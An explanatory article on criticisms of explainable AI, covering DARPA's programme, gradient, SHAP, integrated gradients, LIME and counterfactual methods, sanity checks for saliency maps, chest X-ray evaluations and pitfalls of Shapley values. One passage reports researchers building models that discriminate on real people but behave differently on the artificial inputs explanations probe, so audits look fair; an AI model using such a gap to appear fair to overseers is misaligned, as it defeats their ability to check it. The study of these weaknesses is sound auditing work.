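# Criticisms of explainable AI: reliability, trustworthiness and practical use

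## What do explanation methods produce?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the set of methods that give people an account of why an AI model behaves as it does. Most of these methods deal with black boxes, which are models whose inner workings are secret or too complex for a person to follow. A bank may keep its credit model secret from applicants. A neural network can be a black box even to the engineers who built it, because its behaviour depends on many numerical weights acting together. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) describes a small network that predicted law students' grades from three inputs using 941 weights, whereas large language models have billions.

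An explanation of an AI model's result can be a list of scores, one per input, or an image with the parts that mattered highlighted. It can also be a sentence about what would have changed the result or, with a language model, a paragraph the model writes about its own answer. Critics have objected to all of these, and their objections are hard to judge without knowing what each method computes.

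### Why people want explanations

Many people hesitate to act on a conclusion they cannot check. In *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues imagine ten AI doctors that all diagnose stomach cancer and recommend chemotherapy and radiotherapy. They expect most patients would want to see the cancer pointed out in the scan before accepting treatment.

Developers worry instead that a model may do well on tests for bad reasons. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to sort newsgroup messages into those about Christianity and those about atheism. It classified 94% of the held-out test messages correctly. An explanation of one prediction showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of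 those were in the atheism class. The test messages had the same pattern, so the accuracy figure could not reveal the problem.

Wachter and colleagues proposed that an explanation should help the person affected by a decision understand it, contest it, and learn what to change to get a better result next time. Practitioners also have varied goals. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods. Of these, 59% had wanted to understand patterns in data, 59% to increase trust, and 53% to debug a model. Only 9% mentioned compliance with regulations.

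### The DARPA programme

Early AI programs were easier to explain because they reasoned with rules that people had written and could print the steps they had taken. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that diagnosed blood infections, could list the rules behind a diagnosis. Machine learning models perform much better but lack this advantage, because they build their own internal representations, which need not correspond to anything a person would recognise.

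In August 2016 DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, offered funding for work on the problem. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), it asked for machine learning techniques that would let end users "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems. Its standard example was an intelligence analyst who has to decide which of an algorithm's recommendations to pursue. The agency added in its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) that this user would be an expert in the subject but not in AI.

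DARPA's explainable AI programme ran from May 2017 to 2021. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reports that eleven teams built explainable systems and a twelfth studied the psychology of explanation. DARPA chose the word "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" partly because of this interest in psychology, which also shaped the evaluation plan. Users would perform a task using an explainable system with explanations, with partial explanations and with none, and also using an ordinary system that could not produce explanations. Evaluators would measure users' satisfaction, understanding, trust and task performance. DARPA thus committed early to a demanding standard, judging explanations by whether they helped users.

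Research on understandable models began before the DARPA programme, but Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, credit the programme with turning XAI into a formal research enterprise, helped by the data-protection regulation that the European Union adopted in the same year, 2016.

### Post-hoc explanations and interpretable models

DARPA described three strategies for explainable AI. Researchers could modify deep neural networks to learn features a person can understand. They could build interpretable models, such as short lists of if-then rules, which are designed to be simple enough for a person to follow their steps. Or they could leave a black-box model unchanged, experiment on it from outside, and infer an approximate account of its behaviour. This last approach produces a post-hoc explanation, an account of a model that was not designed to be understood.

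The call reflected a belief that more accurate models are harder to explain, with deep networks the most accurate and least explainable and decision trees the reverse. If that is right, post-hoc methods are attractive because they are meant to explain a model without reducing its accuracy. They came to dominate the field in the following years, and Afroogh and colleagues judge that interpretable designs became something of an afterthought.

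Lundberg and Lee (2017) write in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* that a simple model is its own best explanation, while a complex one needs a second, simpler model to explain it. Nearly every criticism of XAI concerns this second model. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but point out that nobody knows how to build an interpretable large language model, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

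### A refused loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants with the formula

score = min(income, 1) + 0.5 × savings

and lends to anyone who reaches 2. Income counts only up to 1, and each unit of savings adds half a point. An applicant with income 2 and savings 1 scores 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, and the bank refuses the loan. This model is interpretable, since anyone can read the formula, and that makes it a convenient test case: the reader can hold each method's answer against the truth. Below, f is the model, x is the applicant's pair of inputs, and xᵢ is one of the two.

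The cheapest method is the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay put:

gradientᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ at the point x

A small increase in income doesn't change this applicant's score, because their income is already past the cap. A small increase in savings raises the score by half the increase. The gradient is therefore (0, 0.5), with income first. This is a feature attribution, a list of scores for how much each part of the input contributed to an output. For an image model, the list has a score for every pixel. Drawing these scores as colours over the image gives a heat map, or saliency map.

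Giving income a score of 0 seems odd when it supplies two thirds of the applicant's points. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) raised this objection in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, using a tiny network that computes the income term of the loan formula. Its output rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 2, but the gradient at 2 is zero because the function is flat there. They held that an attribution should measure contributions against a reference input, or baseline, that represents the absence of anything that might earn credit. They suggested a black picture as the baseline for images. In the loan example, the natural choice is an applicant with no income and no savings, who scores 0.

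With that reference there are 1.5 points to divide between income and savings. The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for sharing out the winnings of a group, divides them by averaging. Start from the reference, switch the inputs one at a time to the applicant's real values, and note how much the score rises at each switch. Then do the same for every possible order and take the mean for each input. With n inputs the formula is

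φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves out input i, and |S| is the number of inputs in S. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have their real values and the rest have their reference values. The fraction in front is the share of orderings in which exactly the members of S come before i.

The loan score is 0 with neither input, 1 with income alone, 0.5 with savings alone, and 1.5 with both. Income adds 1 whether it comes first or second, and savings adds 0.5 either way, so the Shapley values are 1 for income and 0.5 for savings, which sum to the score of 1.5. These values depend on the reference applicant. If the reference had an income of 1 and no savings, the Shapley value for income would be 0, because raising income from 1 to 2 doesn't change the score.

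Lundberg and Lee built the widely used method SHAP on this idea. They proved that, among explanations that give each input a score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions together. The scores must add up to the model's output. An absent input must get zero. If the model changes so that an input matters as much as before or more, its score must not fall. The proof does not determine how to represent an absent input. SHAP averages the model's output over the values that the missing inputs might take, rather than using one fixed reference. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that how to represent absent inputs is often the most consequential choice in a Shapley explanation. They add that the number of sets doubles with every added input, so exact calculation is generally impractical beyond about 20 inputs and most software estimates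 the values from a sample. Decision trees are an exception, because their structure allows a fast exact calculation.

Integrated gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, keeps the gradient but collects it along the whole straight line from the reference r to the input x:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(r + α(x − r))/∂xᵢ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the reference to 1 at the applicant. Income reaches the cap halfway along the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1), so its gradient is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by the income difference of 2 gives 1. The gradient for savings is 0.5 along the whole line. The result is (1, 0.5), which matches the Shapley values here. The scores always sum to the difference between the output at x and the output at r, a property that the plain gradient lacks.

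LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method of Ribeiro and colleagues, needs no gradients and no view of the model's inside. The software makes up many inputs in the neighbourhood of x, runs the model on each, and fits a simple model g to the results, giving more weight to the closer ones. It looks for the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), with π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

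where the sum runs over the made-up inputs z, and D(x, z) is the distance between z and x. Ω(g) is a penalty that keeps g simple, for instance by limiting how many inputs it may use. The width σ sets how far "near" extends. For a text, the made-up inputs are copies with some words missing; for a picture, copies with some patches greyed out. For the loan they can be applicants with other incomes and savings, and the slopes of the fitted line are the explanation.

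The slope for savings is 0.5 whatever the width, but the slope for income depends on the width. Suppose a simplified LIME counts every neighbour inside a window equally and ignores the rest. If the neighbours' incomes spread evenly from 1 to 3, all of them lie on the flat part of the formula and the slope is 0, as with the gradient. If they spread evenly from 0 to 4, a quarter of them fall below the cap, and the best-fitting line has a slope of about 0.16. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged a related limit: if a model bends sharply even close to x, there may be no straight line that describes it faithfully.

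A counterfactual explanation gives no scores at all. It states what would have had to differ in the input for the output to change. The example that Wachter and colleagues use is an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have approved the loan at £45,000. To find such a statement, a computer searches for an input c that gets the target output t while staying as close as possible to x:

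minimise over c, maximise over λ: λ × (f(c) − t)² + d(x, c)

In practice, the program raises λ step by step, increasing the penalty for missing the target, until the output for c is close enough to t. In the loan case, t is 2. No amount of extra income changes the score, so the missing half point has to come from savings. The nearest successful applicant has income 2 and savings 2. The bank could tell the applicant that one more unit of savings would have got them the loan.

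"Nearest" depends on the distance d. Wachter and colleagues recommend

d(x, c) = Σ |xₖ − cₖ| / MADₖ

where MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much input k usually varies from person to person. Dividing by it makes a change cheap if people commonly differ by that much, and the formula also tends to leave most inputs untouched, which keeps the explanation short. Their law-school network shows what a poor choice does. With an ordinary squared distance, the search took one student's grade-point average from 2.7 to an impossible 8.4. With the recommended distance it left the grades alone and moved the entrance exam score from 18.3 to 34.9.

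Income therefore gets a score of 1 from one method, 0 from another and 0.16 from a third, although all three calculations are correct.

### Methods for larger models

Grad-CAM draws a coarse heat map for an image network. It takes the patterns that a late layer of the network has detected, weights each by how strongly the score for a given label responds to it, and adds them up. Influence functions trace a prediction back to the training data by estimating, without retraining the model, how the prediction would change if developers had left out a particular example.

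Language models have brought two further kinds of explanation. The first, a self-explanation, is the model's own written account of how it reached its answer. The second comes from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that researchers train to split a model's internal activity into parts a person can label, such as one that becomes active when the text is about a certain city. Because the methods vary so widely, "explanation" may mean different things for different methods.

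Researchers and practitioners seem to focus on different explanation methods. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading machine learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 31% dealt with human-understandable concepts inside models, the category that includes sparse autoencoders, and only 18% with feature attribution and heat maps. But 71% of the 34 people in their survey had used feature attribution, and respondents named 16 different techniques of that type. The survey is small, but it suggests that criticism of these older methods still concerns tools that people use.

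### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it matches what the model computes. This is easily confused with its plausibility, which is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Suppose a clerk tells the refused applicant that a higher income would have secured the loan. This is plausible because banks often turn people down for low income, but it is false of this model, in which the applicant's income already contributes as much as it can. The faithful explanation, that even ten times the income would have made no difference, is implausible.

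An explanation of the loan decision can be checked against the formula. A black box allows no such simple check, so a strange explanation is ambiguous. If a heat map for a photograph of a boat highlights the water, the method may be wrong, or the model may really use the water to recognise boats. Sundararajan and colleagues reported that no experimental test they could think of could distinguish between a faulty method, a faulty model and side effects of altering the input. They therefore argued from conditions that any attribution should satisfy. Ribeiro and colleagues instead proposed measuring how closely LIME's simple model agrees with the black box on the made-up inputs. This measures whether the two models give similar outputs near one case, but doesn't show how the black box arrived at its outputs.

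Critics of explainable AI, recently including Moshkovitz et al. and Afroogh et al., raise three objections. The first is that explanations are unreliable, because they often misdescribe the model or change with settings unrelated to it. The second is that they don't justify trust, because an explanation can persuade people without showing that the model's output is right. The third is that they are of little use, because people given an explanation rarely do a task better than people given only the output.

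## Do heat maps show what an image model has learned?

When a network labels a photograph "bird", a heat map that picks out the bird doesn't prove that the network has learned what birds look like. An edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness, also picks out the bird, and it uses no trained network. Researchers long judged heat maps by eye, and Chaszczewicz (2023) points out in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* that none of the best-known gradient-based methods came with a quantitative evaluation.

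### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of whether a heat map reflects what a network has learned. One test replaces the network's weights, which store what it has learned, with random numbers. If the heat map reflects that learning, it should change.

For the weight test, the researchers drew a heat map from a trained network, then randomised its weights one layer at a time, starting nearest the output, until no learned weights were left. After each step, they drew a new map and compared it with the original. They randomised Inception v3, a network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs, in 17 steps. They also tested small networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

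For the label test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it got more than 95% of these false labels right. Because the shuffled labels have no connection to the images, the network can only memorise them, and it does no better than chance on new images. They compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. They illustrate the test with CT scans that are randomly assigned diagnoses. If both networks produce the same maps, the maps cannot explain how a scan relates to its correct diagnosis.

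The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, while guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed. Guided backpropagation computes the gradient but discards negative values at each layer on the way back from the output to the image, which gives cleaner pictures. Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the Grad-CAM map. In the weight test, the maps from both guided methods hardly changed even after the whole network had been randomized. In the label test, the guided backpropagation map changed visibly but still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit.

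For integrated gradients and for gradient × input, which multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, scrambling changed the scores in a way that a person looking at the map could easily miss. The bird was still recognisable after several steps of scrambling, and the correlation between the old and new maps stayed high as long as the researchers ignored whether scores were positive or negative. When they kept the signs, the correlation dropped to zero almost as soon as they had scrambled the top layers.

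### Why a map can look right without the weights

One cause is multiplication by the image itself. Take a linear model, which multiplies each pixel xᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. For this model

gradientᵢ = wᵢ

integrated gradientᵢ = (xᵢ − rᵢ) × wᵢ

where r is the reference input. If the weights are random, the gradient map is pure noise, but the integrated gradients map is a noisy copy of the picture. The effect is strongest for handwritten digits, whose background pixels have the value 0. Anything times 0 is 0, so with a black reference the map is blank outside the digit whatever the weights are.

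The architecture of image networks is another cause. These networks slide small filters across the picture, and Adebayo and colleagues worked out what happens with a single filter of 3 × 3 weights, when the network simply adds up the filter's positive responses. The gradient at pixel (i, j) is

Σ a(i + k, j + l) × w(k, l), with k and l each running over −1, 0 and 1

where a is 1 at positions where the filter responds positively and 0 elsewhere. Across an even patch of sky, the pattern of 1s and 0s is the same around every pixel, so the gradient is constant. At an edge the pattern changes, and the gradient changes with it. The edges therefore show up in the map even if the filter's weights are random. Networks with many layers may behave similarly, though the analysis does not prove it.

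### Objections to the tests

In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) argued that the choice of images had biased the results. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so an untrained network will respond to it, and a trained network should too. The two maps may then agree because the same map is correct for both networks, not because the method is flawed.

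They therefore built tasks in which the correct map was known and an untrained network should give a different one. In one task, each image joined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and the network had to name the espresso and ignore the baboon. The trained network reached about 77% accuracy. In the examples they show, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted only the espresso for the trained network, but highlighted both photographs for an untrained one. Guided backpropagation also passed on digits with an added rectangle or circle, where one network had to name the digit and another the shape. Guided backpropagation therefore depends on the network's weights, at least on some tasks. Chaszczewicz concludes that a failed test applies only to the particular combination of method, network and task tested.

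Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, objected to the scoring. A common measure of whether two maps look alike is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for images with no shared structure. For each patch of the two maps A and B, it includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random dots have a covariance of about 0, which makes the whole factor small. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore do extremely well. The gradients of deep networks resemble noise, which may be part of the reason why the plain gradient passes.

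Binder and colleagues also argued that a good map should sometimes stay the same when a network is randomised. Randomising from the top leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful map must leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one such bypassed layer in the network ResNet-34, the outputs and the map both stayed much the same.

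As a check, Binder and colleagues blurred the 30 regions that each method scored highest and measured how far the network's output fell, averaged over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The output should fall most for the most faithful map. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than the plain gradient, gradient × input and integrated gradients, the reverse of the order in the weight test. They concede that this measure is also imperfect, because blurred patches make images unnatural and different ways of altering an image give different scores.

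Part of the original result still holds. Binder and colleagues accept the weight test as a yes-or-no check of whether the weights affect the map at all. Their point about intact lower layers cannot explain why guided backpropagation maps stayed the same once every layer was random. Yona and Greenfeld offer an explanation for that, but someone with an ordinary photograph of one central object still cannot tell from the map whether the network has learned anything.

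Passing this test, however, is weak evidence that a map is faithful, and methods shouldn't be ranked by how much their maps change. Researchers still infer faithfulness from a pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) presents an image model designed to be easier to interpret, whose maps changed greatly when its developers scrambled the weights. The paper takes this as a sign that the maps highlight the regions the model relies on, but a map of random dots would also have passed.

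### Small changes to the input

Another way to test a heat map is to change the image without changing the network's behaviour. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) trained a network on handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to cancel the shift exactly. The adjusted network had the same gradients as the original and gave the same output for every image, with 98.3% accuracy.

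The plain gradient and guided backpropagation gave identical maps for both networks, but gradient × input did not. The loan formula from the previous section shows why. Suppose the bank records savings as the amount above 1 and adds 0.5 to every score to compensate. The applicant with savings of 1 now has a recorded value of 0 and still scores 1.5. Gradient × input used to attribute 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 of the score to savings, and now attributes 0.5 × 0 = 0, although neither the applicant nor the decision has changed.

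With integrated gradients, the maps matched when the reference was a black image but not when it was all zeros, because 0 now stood for white. Kindermans and colleagues then added a checkerboard pattern to every image and again cancelled it inside the network. The checkerboard appeared in the map with either reference.

Integrated gradients would have given identical maps if the researchers had shifted the reference along with the images, because the formula uses only the gradients and the difference x − r, and neither would have changed. The experiment is therefore less damaging than it looks, but it does show that a user who accepts a default reference may get a map that partly reflects the pixel encoding.

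In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017), Ghorbani, Abid and Zou kept the network fixed and altered photographs too slightly for a person to notice. They used 512 ImageNet photographs that the network had classified correctly, and changed each pixel's brightness by at most 8 levels. The network gave every altered photograph the same label as before, with almost the same confidence. They tested the plain gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares the activity inside the network with its activity on a reference input.

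After random changes of this size, the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels overlapped with the original 1,000 by less than 30% on average. The overall shape of the maps did not change much, so the instability was in the fine detail. Small changes that a program chose to move the map as far as possible had a larger effect, and in one example they shifted the highlighted area from a truck to the cloud above it. Integrated gradients was the hardest of the three to manipulate. Influence functions were also vulnerable. On average, only two of the five most influential training images stayed in the top five.

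Ghorbani and colleagues add that the heat map methods may be working correctly. The loan formula shows how a correct gradient can change abruptly. An applicant with savings of 1 and an income of 0.99 scores 1.49, and one with the same savings and an income of 1.01 scores 1.5. The gradient for income is correctly 1 for the first applicant and 0 for the second, because the formula bends at an income of 1. A deep network has very many such bends, and an image has many thousands of pixels whose small changes can add up. If so, the fragility is in the network, and the map shows it accurately. But a reader who wants to know why the network classified an image as a truck still gets an answer that a little noise would alter.

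### Chest X-rays

Medical images allow another kind of check, because radiologists can outline the abnormality and researchers can compare the outline with the map. Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, did this with two public collections of chest X-rays. One had 10,675 images, some showing pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall), and the other had 14,863, some showing pneumonia. They applied four criteria to eight methods:

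- whether the map finds the abnormality
- whether it changes when the network's weights are random
- whether a second network of the same design, trained separately, gives a similar map
- whether a network of a different design does

No method met all four criteria. For the first, the researchers used a score that is 1 when the highest-scoring pixels coincide exactly with the abnormality. On pneumothorax, the methods scored between 0.024 and 0.224, while a U-Net, a network trained on radiologists' outlines, scored 0.404. On pneumonia, they scored between 0.160 and 0.519, against 0.596 for RetinaNet, a network trained to draw boxes around the abnormality. The researchers also tried using the same picture for every patient, the average of all the outlines in the other images. It scored 0.142 on pneumothorax and 0.465 on pneumonia. Only XRAI, which scores whole regions instead of single pixels,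 did significantly better than this fixed picture.

XRAI nevertheless failed the weight test on both collections. Other results on that test also differed from those of Adebayo and colleagues, although Adebayo co-wrote both papers.

| Method | Photographs, digits and clothing (Adebayo and colleagues) | Pneumothorax (Arun and colleagues) | Pneumonia (Arun and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | pass | fail | pass |
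| Integrated gradients | depends on the measure | fail | fail |
| Grad-CAM | pass | pass | pass |
| Guided backpropagation | fail | pass | pass |
| Guided Grad-CAM | fail | pass | pass |

The difference may come partly from the criterion for passing. Arun and colleagues passed a method if scrambling the network made the method's map less similar to the original map than the maps of two randomly chosen X-rays are to each other. But the reversed result for guided backpropagation also fits Yona and Greenfeld's argument that the outcome depends on the task. Grad-CAM is the only one of the five methods with no recorded failures.

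Retraining the network also changed the maps. When the researchers trained the same design twice on the pneumothorax images, the two sets of maps had SSIM similarity scores between 0.176 and 0.643, compared with 0.976 for two U-Nets. Both sets could still be right, since two networks can reach the same diagnosis from different evidence.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) used a fairer standard by comparing heat maps with radiologists' performance. Two radiologists outlined ten kinds of finding to provide the correct answers, and a separate group of radiologists outlined the same findings to show how well people agree. The study tested seven methods, averaging across 30 networks for each combination of method and network design. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its overlap with the correct outlines was on average 26.6% lower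 than the second group's. On an easier measure, whether the map's highest point fell inside the correct outline, Grad-CAM did 29.4% worse than that group.

Results for individual findings varied widely from the averages. The maps' overlap was 76.2% worse than the radiologists' for lung lesions, but 56.1% better for consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung. The maps did worst on findings that were small, irregular in shape or present in several places. Even accurate networks could produce inaccurate maps. In detecting support devices such as tubes and pacemakers, the networks scored 0.969 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the map's highest point fell on the device only 36% of the time.

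Both studies show that heat maps are poor at locating disease, and Arun and colleagues sensibly recommend training a network specifically to locate it if a hospital needs that. The studies provide weaker evidence about whether heat maps are faithful to what a network has learned. Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a chest tube, so a network may learn to detect the tube instead of the condition. A map that highlighted the tube would then be faithful and would expose a serious flaw, but it would score badly against the radiologist's outline. Saporta and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the method or the network is at fault when a map highlights the wrong area.

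### Heat maps since then

Later medical studies have not settled the question, and their results vary with the type of image and what reviewers were asked. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist reviewed 150 Grad-CAM maps from three sets of 3D scans. Only 37 highlighted the right slice, and none pointed to the core of the lesion. Maps from the attention weights of a transformer, a newer kind of network, did better.

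*PulmoX-Net*, which presents a classifier for lung disease, reports much more favourable results for the same method. Clinicians reviewed 100 Grad-CAM maps and found that 95% matched the expected region completely or partly, though 9% highlighted visible artefacts. All 100 maps came from images that the network had classified correctly, and counting partial matches makes the standard easy to meet. The paper treats the maps as only a rough guide to location.

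Heat maps can also match medical knowledge on images from some sources but not others. In *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, maps for networks that detect glaucoma from photographs of the eye centred on the upper and lower parts of the optic disc, in line with medical criteria. On images from other sources, the networks were less accurate and the maps no longer matched those criteria.

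Heat map methods have improved for particular tasks. *Instance-level quantitative saliency in multiple sclerosis lesion segmentation* describes maps that explain one lesion at a time in brain scans that show many. It also reports that features drawn from such maps have helped a network detect lesions more accurately, which suggests that the maps carry some information about the network.

Researchers still commonly judge heat maps by eye. *LungCraft*, a paper on a system for diagnosing lung cancer, takes the overlap between Grad-CAM maps and tumours as confirmation that the model's attention corresponds to clinical reasoning. The overlap shows at most where the relevant pixels are, and the network could be using them in a way no doctor would. Asking people which maps they prefer does not help much either. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving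 Data*, describes a survey in which 148 people chose the best heat maps for photographs of animals. They tended to choose maps that highlighted features they already expected to matter, such as a tiger's stripes, so the survey measured how plausible the maps looked to them.

Heat maps are more reliable as a source of hypotheses that someone then tests by other means. Stefanowski also reports on face-recognition networks that consistently misclassified people wearing neckties as not smiling. Heat maps helped his team trace the error to the necktie, which the networks had linked to gender. The team then used several techniques to remove the link. Most improved standard measures of fairness, which the team calculated from the networks' predictions rather than the maps.

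## What do feature scores say about a model?

Heat maps are hard to judge partly because nobody knows exactly how a large image network reaches its output. But a correct score can lead to a false conclusion even when the model is short enough to write on one line. Someone who sees a high score for a feature may wrongly infer that the model uses the feature, that the feature is related to the outcome, or that increasing it would increase the output.

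### Filling in an absent feature

A feature's Shapley value measures how much the model's output changes, on average, when that feature is added to those already present. Most models cannot run with a feature missing, so the software has to fill in a value. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar et al., 2020) contrasts two ways to do this. The interventional method draws the missing values from the whole population, while the conditional method draws them only from people who match the case on the features that are present.

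Suppose a lender has two records of each applicant's income, x₁ from the tax office and x₂ from the employer, and the two always agree. Both give income as a difference from the average, so each has a mean of 0. The model uses only the tax record:

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁

For an applicant with x₁ = x₂ = 1, the average output is as follows.

| Features present | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
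| none | 0 | 0 |
| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 0 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 |

The methods differ only when x₂ is present alone. The interventional method then fills in x₁ from the whole population, whose mean is 0. The conditional method fills it in from people with x₂ = 1, all of whom also have x₁ = 1. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives

interventional: φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 0)] = 1, φ₂ = ½[(0 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = 0

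conditional: φ₁ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½, φ₂ = ½[(1 − 0) + (1 − 1)] = ½

The conditional method gives half the credit to a record that the model never uses. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) used a similar example to argue that only the interventional method is right. It argued that a program's inputs cause its output, however the features are related in the world, so to find the effect of one input, one should set it and leave the others to vary as they usually do. Lundberg and Lee had defined SHAP by the conditional method but approximated it with the interventional one because the conditional method is hard to compute. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the interventional method should have been the definition.

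Kumar and colleagues found serious problems with both. The conditional method can reveal a proxy, a feature that stands in for another. If a lender's model uses neighbourhood, and neighbourhood predicts race, race can get a non-zero score even though it is not an input. But the method requires an estimate of how all the features depend on one another, and adding a redundant column changes its scores.

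Adding a copy of one feature can change the scores by a surprising amount. Suppose a model multiplies two independent features, A and B, each with a mean of 0, and both equal 1 in the case being explained. The output is 1. The average output is 0 when only one feature is known, so whichever feature is added second raises it to 1. Averaged over both orders, each feature scores ½. Now add C, an exact copy of B. A adds nothing when it comes first, which happens in a third of the orders, and adds 1 otherwise. Its score rises to ⅔, while B and C get ⅙ each. A now scores four times as high as B, although the model's output is the same as before for every real case.

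The interventional method would give C a score of 0 if the model did not use it. But the method runs the model on cases that cannot exist, such as an applicant whose two income records disagree. The model was not trained on such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but that output still affects the scores. Kumar and colleagues cite researchers who exploited this by building models that discriminated among real people but behaved differently on the artificial cases, so that the explanations looked fair.

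Chen, Janizek and colleagues, including Lundberg and Lee, replied in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the right method depends on the purpose. Interventional scores are true to the model, because any feature it does not use gets 0. Conditional scores are true to the data, because features that carry the same information share the credit. The researchers trained a model on health survey data from 25,535 people to predict who would die within five years, leaving out body mass index. The conditional scores still gave body mass index some importance, because it is correlated with features the model did use.

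They also ran an experiment in favour of each method. In the first, they trained a model to predict which borrowers on a lending site would default. For each applicant they ranked the features by score and then set them to the population average one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. This result was close to inevitable, because for a linear model the interventional score is

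φᵢ = βᵢ × (xᵢ − μᵢ)

where βᵢ is the feature's weight and μᵢ its mean. That is exactly how much the output falls when the feature moves to its mean.

The experiment in favour of conditional scores is more informative. The researchers used real measurements of the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients to simulate a drug response that depended on 40 of those genes. They trained a type of linear model that tends to pick one feature from a group of correlated ones. The conditional scores placed more of the 40 genes near the top of the ranking. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer that list, since a gene may affect the response even if the model used a correlated gene instead.

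Chen and colleagues think that most uses of explainable AI call for scores that are true to the model. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice between interventional and conditional scores as controversial. The choice matters when checking a model for discrimination. A model with an interventional score of 0 for race may still treat races differently by using a proxy, and a conditional score for race can be non-zero even if the model does not use race.

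### Features that cancel noise

A feature can also get a large score because the model uses it to clean up another feature. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, start from the following case, in which the target z is either 1 or −1:

x₁ = z + noise

x₂ = noise

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ − x₂ = z

The model is always right, although x₂ by itself carries no information about z. Statisticians call a feature like x₂ a suppressor variable.

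Suppose that z is 1 and the noise is 3, so x₁ = 4 and x₂ = 3. If the noise has a mean of 0, the interventional Shapley values are 4 and −3, and integrated gradients with a reference of zero gives the same scores. So x₂, which is unrelated to the target, gets a score three times the size of the output. The gradient is (1, −1), and LIME's weights are roughly proportional to it. A counterfactual explanation also changes x₂, because the nearest point at which the output reaches 0 and the classification switches is x₁ = x₂ = 3.5.

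The conditional method reduces x₂'s score, but not to zero. If the noise is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2, the expected output is about 0.76 given only x₁ = 4, and 0 given only x₂. The scores are then about 0.88 for x₁ and 0.12 for x₂.

*Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024, revised April 2026) gives a medical example in which a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age, and normal blood pressure depends on age. A good model will use age to work out how far a patient's blood pressure is from normal. A doctor who sees a high score for age may wrongly infer that age is a risk factor.

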